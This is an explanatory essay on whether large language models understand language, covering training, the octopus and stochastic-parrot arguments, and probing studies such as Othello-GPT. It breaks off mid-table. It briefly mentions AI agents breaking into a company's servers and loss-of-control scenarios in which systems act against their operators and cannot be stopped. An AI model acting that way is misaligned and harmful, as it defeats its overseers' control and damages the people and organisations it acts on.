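# Whether current AI systems are powerful but fundamentally limited, and what that implies for regulating them

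## What "understanding" means and why it enters arguments about regulation

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs understand anything or only reproduce patterns from their training data. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that in a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

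People often carry this disagreement into arguments about law. Someone who thinks LLMs only match patterns may conclude that warnings of an AI catastrophe are overblown and that laws meant to prevent one are a mistake. Someone else may conclude from the same belief that governments should keep such erratic systems out of hospitals and power grids until their developers can vouch for them. Both inferences depend on what "understanding" means and on some facts about how developers build the systems.

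### How developers build an LLM

Developers start by collecting and filtering text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common program cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness". In the first stage, pre-training, the network takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token a little more probable in future.

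The penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes bring large penalties. Pre-training lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

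A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. They also use human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards the kind they prefer. In a further stage, the model attempts tasks whose results software can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code that runs correctly. The algorithm reinforces whatever led to success, whether or not the output resembles anything a person wrote. Developers use this method to produce "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

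Finally, developers connect the model to other software. A program treats some of the model's output as commands, such as database queries. It carries them out, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. A system that repeats this loop many times in pursuit of a goal is called an agent. The tools can matter as much as the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, which connects an LLM to public genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), while LLMs without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

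### What "it only predicts the next word" leaves open

The phrase accurately describes the pre-training objective, and every LLM still produces its output one token at a time, but it doesn't describe what the network learned from training on that objective. The penalty depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct token, so any internal procedure that yields good probabilities will lower it. To complete the text "17 × 24 =", a network might have memorized the answer, 408, or it might have learned some way of multiplying. Both lower the penalty on this line, but only the second helps with products that never appeared in the training data.

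Keller and Eisenmann compare training with evolution. Natural selection has simple criteria, survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. A simple objective can therefore produce complicated processing. The comparison shows only that this is possible, because many organisms under the same selection stayed very simple. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network contains anything complicated.

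Sometimes the experiment reveals a crude shortcut. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a system reads a short argument, such as one for letting felons vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system must then pick which of two statements fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human scores. Researchers then found that words like "not" helped predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove that clue, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. This is pattern matching in the sense that matters for regulation, because the system gets correct answers from regularities in the data and stops getting them when the surface form of the problem changes. BERT is much smaller than current models, and its failure proves nothing about them,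 but it does show why a high score alone cannot settle whether a system understands.

### Accounts of understanding

Chen, Grimm and colleagues argue in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, that the question of whether an AI system understands something has no answer until the person asking it has specified the system, the target that the system supposedly understands, and what understanding consists in. They sort the existing views on the last point into two core accounts.

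On an ability-based account, understanding something means being able, across a range of situations, to make predictions, solve problems, and answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. On a model-based account, it means having the right internal representation of that thing. Researchers who hold this view look inside networks for "world models", which are representations whose structure mirrors some part of the world.

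Either account can include further requirements. One concerns causal history. Perhaps a system understands strawberries only if its representations trace back, in the right way, to actual strawberries, whether through photographs, sensors or the writing of people who have eaten them. The other concerns conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is yet," she means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly.

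The review's central example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP returns the entry for that time from a table of recorded observations. EQUATION computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of questions correctly and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, while the recorded falls took place in air.

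Now ask both programs about a time that the table does not contain. Suppose the table has entries for whole seconds only, and the question concerns 2.5 seconds. With g = 9.81 metres per second squared, EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × 9.81 × 2.5² = 0.5 × 9.81 × 6.25 ≈ 30.7 metres.

LOOK-UP has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so it returns nothing. A programmer could patch it to return the midpoint between the neighbouring entries. If those entries match the formula (19.6 metres at 2 seconds and 44.1 at 3), the patched program returns 31.9 metres, which is over a metre too far. The midpoint would be correct if distance grew at a constant rate, but it grows with the square of time.

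| Account of understanding | What counts | Which program ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based, using the original test | Share of correct answers | LOOK-UP, by 83% to 76% |
| Ability-based, using new cases | Correct answers for times outside the table | EQUATION |
| Model-based | An internal representation of how distance depends on time | EQUATION |
| Either account plus causal history | A suitable link to real falling objects | Depends on the target: LOOK-UP may qualify for the particular falls in its records, EQUATION for gravity in general |
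| Either account plus conscious experience | What, if anything, the program experiences | Neither |

The row on causal history needs a qualification. If LOOK-UP's table holds real measurements, it has a direct but narrow link to the world, including the effects of air resistance. Nobody has specified where EQUATION came from, but Chen and colleagues reason that its formula is good evidence that measurements of real objects shaped it at some point.

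The first two rows matter most for anyone who relies on test scores, since the same account gives opposite rankings depending on what the test contains. If LOOK-UP gets 83% on times in its table and 0% on other times, and EQUATION gets 76% on both, LOOK-UP falls behind once new times make up more than 7/83 of the test, or about one question in twelve. A benchmark that resembles the training data can therefore put the wrong system first, because in real work more than one case in twelve is usually new. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of pre-release scores to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

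Both core accounts have difficulties. An ability-based verdict has to go beyond the evidence, since no finite test covers every case to which the supposed ability applies. Developers also tune their systems to well-known tests, which makes a good score less informative. A model-based verdict needs reliable methods for interpreting a network's internal workings, and the existing methods work only under limited conditions. A deeper problem is that a representation has to affect behaviour before it counts as understanding. Most people would not say that someone understood gravity if their brain encoded Newton's law but they regularly misapplied it. In practice researchers want both kinds of evidence, and understanding on either account comes in degrees.

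Regulators already rely on such inferences when they license people. A high mark in the bar exam counts as evidence that a law graduate is fit to practise, because people who score well also tend to have experience and be able to handle unfamiliar cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10%, according to the figure Chen and colleagues cite. But it had no experience of meeting clients, and the correlation that justifies the exam for humans may not hold for a machine.

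### Which system is in question

"Do LLMs understand?" is also vague about its subject. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- A base system is a type of architecture or learning method, such as the class of LLMs as a whole, before anyone has trained a particular one.
- A trained system is one finished model with fixed weights, such as GPT-4.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources while it runs, such as web search or a person's step-by-step prompts.
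- A distributed system is a combination of models, tools and people taken as a single unit. The understanding need not reside in any one part, much as a scientific community may understand something that none of its members grasps completely.

A claim about AI can hold at one level, such as the trained model, and fail at another, such as doctors using the model. Lin describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial using the same cases, doctor and model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, against 75% with conventional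 resources. This gain came from how the doctors and the model worked together, so a law that covers only the trained model will not account for differences of this size, whether they improve or worsen results.

### Why consciousness is a separate question

Much of the public argument about whether AI "really" understands is about whether it is conscious. Philosophers disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness. For example, someone might know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then see the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Their grasp of the difference improves, and some philosophers hold that a being without conscious imagination could not improve in this way.

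If they are right, a machine without experience lacks one kind of understanding, but nothing follows about what it can do. EQUATION returns 30.7 metres whether or not it has an inner life, and a model can write working code or find a flaw in a bank's software whether or not it has one. We can find out what a system can do by testing it, but evidence about whether it is conscious would have to come from a theory of consciousness. No such theory is widely accepted, and there is no agreed way to measure experience. There is no need to wait for philosophers to settle that question before deciding how dangerous a system is, because their answer could not change the assessment.

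Lin similarly distinguishes competence at tasks from agency, by which he means having beliefs, desires and intentions. He says current models have considerable "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack human-like understanding and conscious experience. The same distinction separates the question of what protection people need, which depends partly on what a system can do, from the question of what people owe to the system, which depends partly on whether it can suffer.

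### Two arguments from the same premise

The inference from limited machines to light regulation is seldom more than a sentence long in debate. Reconstructed in steps, it runs:

1. Present AI systems lack understanding.
2. What lacks understanding cannot cause a catastrophe.
3. Safety rules should match the size of the risk.
4. Therefore strict safety rules for AI are unjustified.

The conclusion follows only if "understanding" means the same thing in the first two steps, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both true. If it means conscious experience, or bodily acquaintance with the things that words stand for, step 1 is plausible but step 2 is false, because viruses have neither and still cause pandemics that kill millions. If it means ability across a wide range of situations, step 2 has some force, at least for loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intent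 and nobody can stop them in time. A machine that cannot cope with surprises would probably not get far against people trying to switch it off. But step 1 is then an empirical claim about particular systems at a particular date. A new model can overturn it, and laws usually stay in force longer than a model stays on the market.

Several arguments and kinds of evidence bear on step 1. The philosophical argument that text alone cannot teach meaning concerns causal history and, in some versions, internal representation. Studies of how language models work internally test the model-based reading. Apple's experiments with altered mathematics problems and puzzles test the ability-based reading. So do recent results in research mathematics and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to resist memorisation.

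Step 2 is tested differently, by whether systems whose understanding is disputed can do serious damage. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that such systems manage text statistically and understand none of its content, so their apparent agency in language is separate from intelligence. Anyone who accepts this accepts a strong form of step 1 but has one less reason to believe step 2, since a system might act effectively without understanding anything. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a case of AI agents doing real harm. The laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices concerns misuse, where the relevant unit is the person and the model together. The person can supply the intention and judgement, and the model need only supply what the person lacks.

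Step 3 is less obvious than it sounds, because risk depends on severity as well as probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of a thousand lives, so an unlikely harm can still be a large risk. The evidence is also slow to arrive, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a dilemma for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and the safety laws now in force are attempts to set rules under that uncertainty. The proposal to treat AI as a normal technology is to respond to the uncertainty with resilience, meaning stronger defences and better recovery, instead of restricting the technology. The autumn 2026 dispute over slowing AI and over the bills in Congress is again largely about step 3.

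The rival argument keeps the first step and goes the other way:

1. Present AI systems lack understanding.
2. What lacks understanding fails unpredictably.
3. Machines that fail unpredictably need stricter rules than machines whose failures people can foresee.
4. Therefore AI needs stricter rules.

Lin comes close to this when he writes that treating LLMs as mere parrots "understates risks arising from unreliability, scale, and misuse", although he would not accept step 1 without qualification. Mitchell and Krakauer reason in the opposite direction, taking unpredictable errors as a sign that understanding is missing. Bengio and colleagues reported such errors in February 2026, describing leading systems' capabilities as "jagged", with expert-level answers in science alongside trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic mistakes in a long task. Apple's tests are also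 relevant to this step because they measure how far performance falls when a familiar problem changes form.

Step 2 is still too strong. On most accounts LOOK-UP understands nothing about gravity, yet anyone who can read the table can predict exactly when it will fail, because it fails on every time the table doesn't list. An LLM's failures are hard to foresee because nobody outside the developer can inspect the training data, the data is too large for anyone to read, and even the developer knows little about what the network learned from it. The case for caution therefore rests on ignorance about the system. It would still hold if the system turned out to understand a good deal, as long as nobody could say where its understanding stops.

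The rival argument also supports different rules from those that people worried about catastrophe usually have in mind. The clearest harms from unreliable chatbots so far are modest. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false information. Operator liability and human checks on the output deal with such failures reasonably well. Unreliability can even reduce some dangers, because a tool that fails at random is poorly suited to a long and delicate crime. The argument is strongest where a single failure can do great harm, as in medicine or the control of a power grid, and it has little bearing on a model that is reliable enough for an attacker to use. After *Mata*, some courts began to require lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI, which protects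 judges from invented precedents but does nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company's servers.

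## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that LLMs understand nothing comes from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Bender and Koller (2020) claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system that learns only from text has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it sees. They wrote when the leading models were BERT and GPT-2, but their argument depends on what the training data contain, not on the model's size. It therefore belongs with the view that understanding requires the right causal history.

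### The octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey or get done. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

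A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, which stays the same in every use. A speaker who wants fresh air picks a sentence with a suitable standing meaning, such as "Open the window!" The listener works out the standing meaning from the sentence, then uses what they know about the speaker and the room to infer the intent. This last step can take a lot of outside knowledge. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

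With these definitions, the argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that show only one side of it.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English, but he is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, who has never seen rope or a coconut, answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages.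 A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she is talking about.

The authors tried this on GPT-2, which answered the plea for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times, and it produced seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They thought such sums were probably beyond any pure language model.

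That prediction failed within months. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, recounts how the blogger Gwern Branwen gave such prompts to GPT-3, a larger model trained in the same way. It got the sums right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Bender answered that the story shows what is missing from a model's input and was never meant as a test. This is fair to the argument itself, since none of its four steps mentions a test. But Bender and Koller also claim that a text-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". No number of passed tests can refute that claim, and a regulator cannot use it to predict which tasks the system will fail.

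### How it differs from the Chinese Room

People often confuse the octopus thought experiment with an older one, the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. The person follows rule books to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the person follows the program perfectly without understanding any Chinese.

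Searle assumes the machine performs perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller doubt that a system trained on text alone could do so. Searle thought that adding cameras and microphones would not help, since they would only pass more symbols into the room, but Bender and Koller accept that a machine might learn meaning if its training connected words to the world. Searle's argument therefore applies to every digital computer but sets no limit on what a computer can do. Bender and Koller's octopus argument applies only to training on text alone, which developers can change.

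### Whether text carries traces of the world

Step 3 looks strongest in Bender and Koller's programming example. They imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then asking it to run a program. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, but the model has seen only code, never what happens when a program runs.

But much of that code consists of unit tests, in which programmers write down what a function should return. A test might read `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. A model that has read as far as the comma must predict "49", and the reliable way to do so is to work out what `square` does to 7, which is the same task as running the program. Bender and Koller concede that unit tests provide "partial grounding", but they think a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. *To Dissect an Octopus*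 convincingly replies that the tests are already in the text and that the model needs no special instruction to learn from them.

The essay makes a similar point about colour. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He swims ashore, and A shows him an example of each end of each scale. After these six demonstrations he can pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown him anything lavender, so he must have learned part of the word's meaning under water. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites similar experiments. In one, a model trained on text recovered the main geometry of colour space, and in another, LLMs needed only a few real examples to match their colour words to actual colours. Step 3 is therefore too strong, although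 the octopus still needs the six demonstrations.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist, went further in interviews in 2023, arguing that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. His example was a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a model has to follow the clues. Piantadosi and Hill argue similarly that human thought produces text much as gravity produces the movements of the moon, and that astronomers can infer gravity from those movements. They also cite a mathematical result showing that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions.

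Sutskever's argument is good for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect, and shortcuts also improve prediction. A model could beat chance on detective novels by always naming the least suspicious character. Writers also report the world unevenly, mentioning black sheep disproportionately often because white ones seem unremarkable. BERT's top two completions for "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird", which make the sentence false but often appear near the word "robin". Even a perfect predictor of text would primarily be a model of what people write. So the argument gives a reason to expect that training rewards building a model of the world, but it cannot show that a particular network has built one.

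Bender and Koller's other support for step 3 comes from child development. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Bender and Koller infer that machines should not be expected to learn from form alone either. This evidence is weak. Television shows pictures along with the words, so by their own standard the children who watched it had some grounding, and it did not help. Sound distinctions are also part of form, and Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a good deal about form from passive exposure, so children and machines evidently need different things to learn it.

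### Whether meaning requires contact with the world

Piantadosi and Hill reject step 1. They argue that a word's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, could be made of glass, exist only online or be larger than a house, so nobody learns the concept by surveying stamps. People call something a stamp because they pay for it and it gets a letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Other terms, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", have no object to point at, yet people reason with them well.

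Bender and Koller anticipated something like this and replied that a theory of meaning that leaves out intents ignores what language is for. The dispute is partly about what the word "meaning" should cover, but it is also substantive, because a system of concepts has to connect to the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that this holds even for inferentialism, the theory that a sentence's meaning lies in the inferences people draw to and from it. A speaker has to be able to go from seeing a cat to "this is a cat", and from "the stove is hot" to keeping their hand away.

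Piantadosi and Hill don't deny this. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they agree that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller allow that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call that reflection part of meaning, and it is hard to see how a model's behaviour would depend on the answer.

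A different reply is that individuals can refer to things they have had no contact with. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's version. Most people who mention the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano have never perceived either. Their words refer because they belong to a community in which those words have a history of use, and an LLM trained on the community's writing might inherit the reference. But people who mention Peano also intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention. Even if the reply succeeds and the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, he still can't find one.

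### Systems that learn from more than text

The reply that matters most for current systems concerns step 2. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings. They say that their argument does not cover systems trained on other tasks, and that a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what speakers intend. Ohmer, Bruno and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, mention researchers who think the training of at least some LLMs already goes beyond form.

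Several kinds of training now give models more than text alone. When a model writes code and software runs it against tests, the outcome provides the information that Bender and Koller's Java example leaves out. Developers also train many models on images paired with descriptions, which provide the link between the word "coconut" and what a coconut looks like that the octopus lacked. When people rate a model's answers, their ratings give some information about whether they got what they wanted. Bender and Koller recommend something similar, dialogues annotated with whether the communication succeeded.

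These sources vary in how well they ground a model's language in the world. Running code settles what a program does, which is about as good as grounding gets. A web search mostly returns more text, which may be no closer to the world than the training data. Human ratings show that a person liked an answer, and people sometimes like false ones. A defender of the octopus argument could therefore fall back on the weaker claim that current models understand code better than they understand coconuts or grief. That is plausible, but it is a claim about degree, and researchers would have to test it subject by subject.

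Bender (2024) maintains this position in slides for a talk to linguists, describing a language model as a model of how word forms are distributed in text and finding "nothing like understanding" in it. This is a defensible description of pre-training, but it leaves out the later stages of training.

### LeCun and Browning on what language leaves out

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the philosopher Jacob Browning published the essay "AI and the Limits of Language" in *Noema* magazine in 2022. People often cite it alongside the octopus paper, but it makes a different argument. LeCun and Browning accept that a system can learn something real from text, but they argue that language holds only a small, heavily compressed part of what people know. Much of the rest is practical skill, perception and a sense of how objects behave, which people use to fill in what sentences leave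 unsaid. LeCun and Browning conclude that a system trained on language alone will have a shallow understanding, however long it is trained.

The objections to step 3 do not defeat this argument, because it is consistent with text carrying information about the world. It also leads to more definite predictions. Models trained on text should do badly at tasks such as clearing a kitchen table, where most of the relevant knowledge was never written down. There is less reason to expect them to fail at programming, contract law or the parts of mathematics that people do on paper. The same is true of breaking into computer systems, where both the target and the tools consist largely of text, so someone could accept everything in the essay and still worry a great deal about cyberattacks.

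### Whether the argument limits what a system can do

Even if Bender and Koller are right that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, their discussion of machine translation suggests that little follows about what such a system cannot do. Researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired sentences. Bender and Koller admit that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they reply that accurate translation might not require understanding.

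That may be true of translation. But if every success can be redescribed in this way, the argument no longer predicts anything and is only about how to use the word "understand". *To Dissect an Octopus* gives a similar case. The Winograd Schema Challenge was a test of common sense built to defeat statistical shortcuts. When asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed, Leora Morgenstern, one of the test's proposers, said that the test would then not be what its designers had thought. She turned out to be right, because the test contained unintended clues, much like the ones BERT had relied on. But if someone gave that answer every time a system passed a test, no test result could change their mind.

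Extending the octopus story shows why this matters for risk. Suppose the cable also controls a water pump on A's island, and the octopus has noticed that the message "PUMP OFF" is usually followed by complaints about flooding. The octopus can flood A's camp by sending that message, even though it has never seen a pump, because the pump responds to the words regardless of whether the sender understands them. An AI agent's output can likewise trigger actions in the systems that receive it, so the octopus argument does not show that the agent is harmless.

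The octopus would still be at a disadvantage when something new happened, such as the pump jamming, because he could not go and look at it. An agent that reads the result of each command and adjusts the next one has less of this problem.

### What the stochastic parrots paper added

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the claim about meaning part of an argument about harm. They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Google, where Timnit Gebru co-led a team on the ethics of AI, had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She left the company in December 2020, and the two sides still dispute the circumstances. The affair made the paper famous.

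Most of the paper is about other matters. To check whether those parts depend on the claim about meaning, a reader can assume the claim is false and see what changes.

| Problem | Example in the paper | If the model did understand |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cost | Designing and training one model emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of CO₂, about 57 times an average person's yearly emissions | Emissions would be the same |
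| Bias | GPT-2's developers gathered text through links on Reddit, and 67% of its US users were men in a 2016 survey | People understand what they read and still pick up prejudices from it |
| Documentation | Developers collect more data than anyone can describe afterwards | The data would be just as hard to check |
| Privacy | Attackers can extract personal information from a model, and larger models are more vulnerable | The information would still be there |
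| Misuse | GPT-3 can write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, which could help extremists recruit | The propaganda might get better |

The figures are old and come from much smaller models than today's, but the right-hand column does not depend on them.

Misplaced trust is a harder case. Bender and colleagues argue that readers of fluent text automatically imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, and so trust text that nobody vouches for. This explanation draws on the claim about meaning, but the harm does not depend on that claim. In their example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The arrest required only a fluent mistake and officers who did not check it. A human translator who understood both languages could also have made a mistake, but the police could then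 have asked the translator about it, and a court could have held the translator responsible.

The paper's recommendations follow from these problems. Developers should budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document. Before starting a project, they should imagine that it has failed and work back to the possible causes. The authors also ask whether developers could watermark synthetic text so that others can detect it, and they urge particular caution with systems that imitate people. A reader who thinks that LLMs understand a great deal could agree with all of this.

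### Bender and Hanna's conclusions for policy

Bender developed the political side in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They regard "AI" as largely a marketing term that companies use to sell automation that worsens jobs and public services. They want companies to disclose what data they train on and where they use automated systems, and to answer for the results under laws on discrimination, labour and privacy. In April 2023, Bender had already ended her University of Washington class slides, *Neural language models*, with a link to a new joint statement in which four US agencies said that existing laws also apply to automated systems.

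Bender and Hanna also reject talk of human extinction. They argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse both exaggerate the technology's power and draw attention away from the people it already harms. Bender takes the same position in her comments on the news coverage of 2026.

The evidence on bias, documentation and misplaced trust supports the demand for accountability well, and would do so even if the octopus argument failed. Rejecting extinction talk requires a further premise about what the systems cannot do, which the octopus argument does not supply, so the rejection has to rest on Bender and Hanna's other reasons. Companies do gain when people believe their products are immensely powerful, but that belief may still be correct. Legislators also have limited time, and a law about hypothetical disasters could crowd out one about wrongful arrests.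 How often that happens is an empirical question, and some rules serve both purposes. If developers had to document their training data, one inspector could search it for racial stereotypes and another for instructions on growing dangerous viruses.

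## What researchers find when they look inside language models

Researchers can test whether training has built a model of the world inside a particular network, because they can record every number the network computes and change any of them while it runs. These tests provide the evidence that counts on the model-based account, which equates understanding with having the right internal representation. The clearest experiments use small networks trained on a world that the researchers know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a planet's orbit.

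### A game board inside a network that saw only moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Legal moves therefore depend on the current colours of the discs.

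The network, called Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of up to 60 squares, such as C5 or D6. The lists didn't show the board or indicate that C5 is next to C4 or that discs have colours. After the network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

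The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. Each of its eight layers turns the moves so far into a list of 512 numbers, called activations. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from these numbers. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The comparison matters because a probe can itself learn to reconstruct part of the board from almost any scrambled record of the moves.

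A probe shows that information about the board is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues picked a square, calculated the changes to the activations that would change the probe's output to a different colour there, and let the network finish its computation with the altered activations. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer, because those layers still drew on unedited information.

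If the network uses this representation, its predictions should now fit the edited board. For a board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the network averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, measured against the new board. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers created boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained those positions, so the network could not have been recalling what usually came next. This is strong evidence that it was computing legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

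Li and colleagues had also tried a simpler, linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It was wrong about more than 20% of squares, and they concluded that the network must store the board in some more complicated form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the probe had been trained to detect the wrong distinction. Othello-GPT mainly records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

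A linear representation is also easy to edit. Each category corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so changing a square takes one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the list of activations, v is the direction for, say, "mine" at that square, and α sets the size of the push. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the more elaborate method.

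Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer of the network than the complete internal board. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. Yet editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once. The basic finding also extends beyond this one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

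### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

A network can also predict well without a coherent model of its world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

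They therefore propose two tests that cover more than the next move. In the compression test, the network should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same position. In the distinction test, the two sequences lead to different positions, and the network should identify the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the same streets. The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that it had not seen together in training.

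The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had rated least likely, while making sure the destination was still reachable.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
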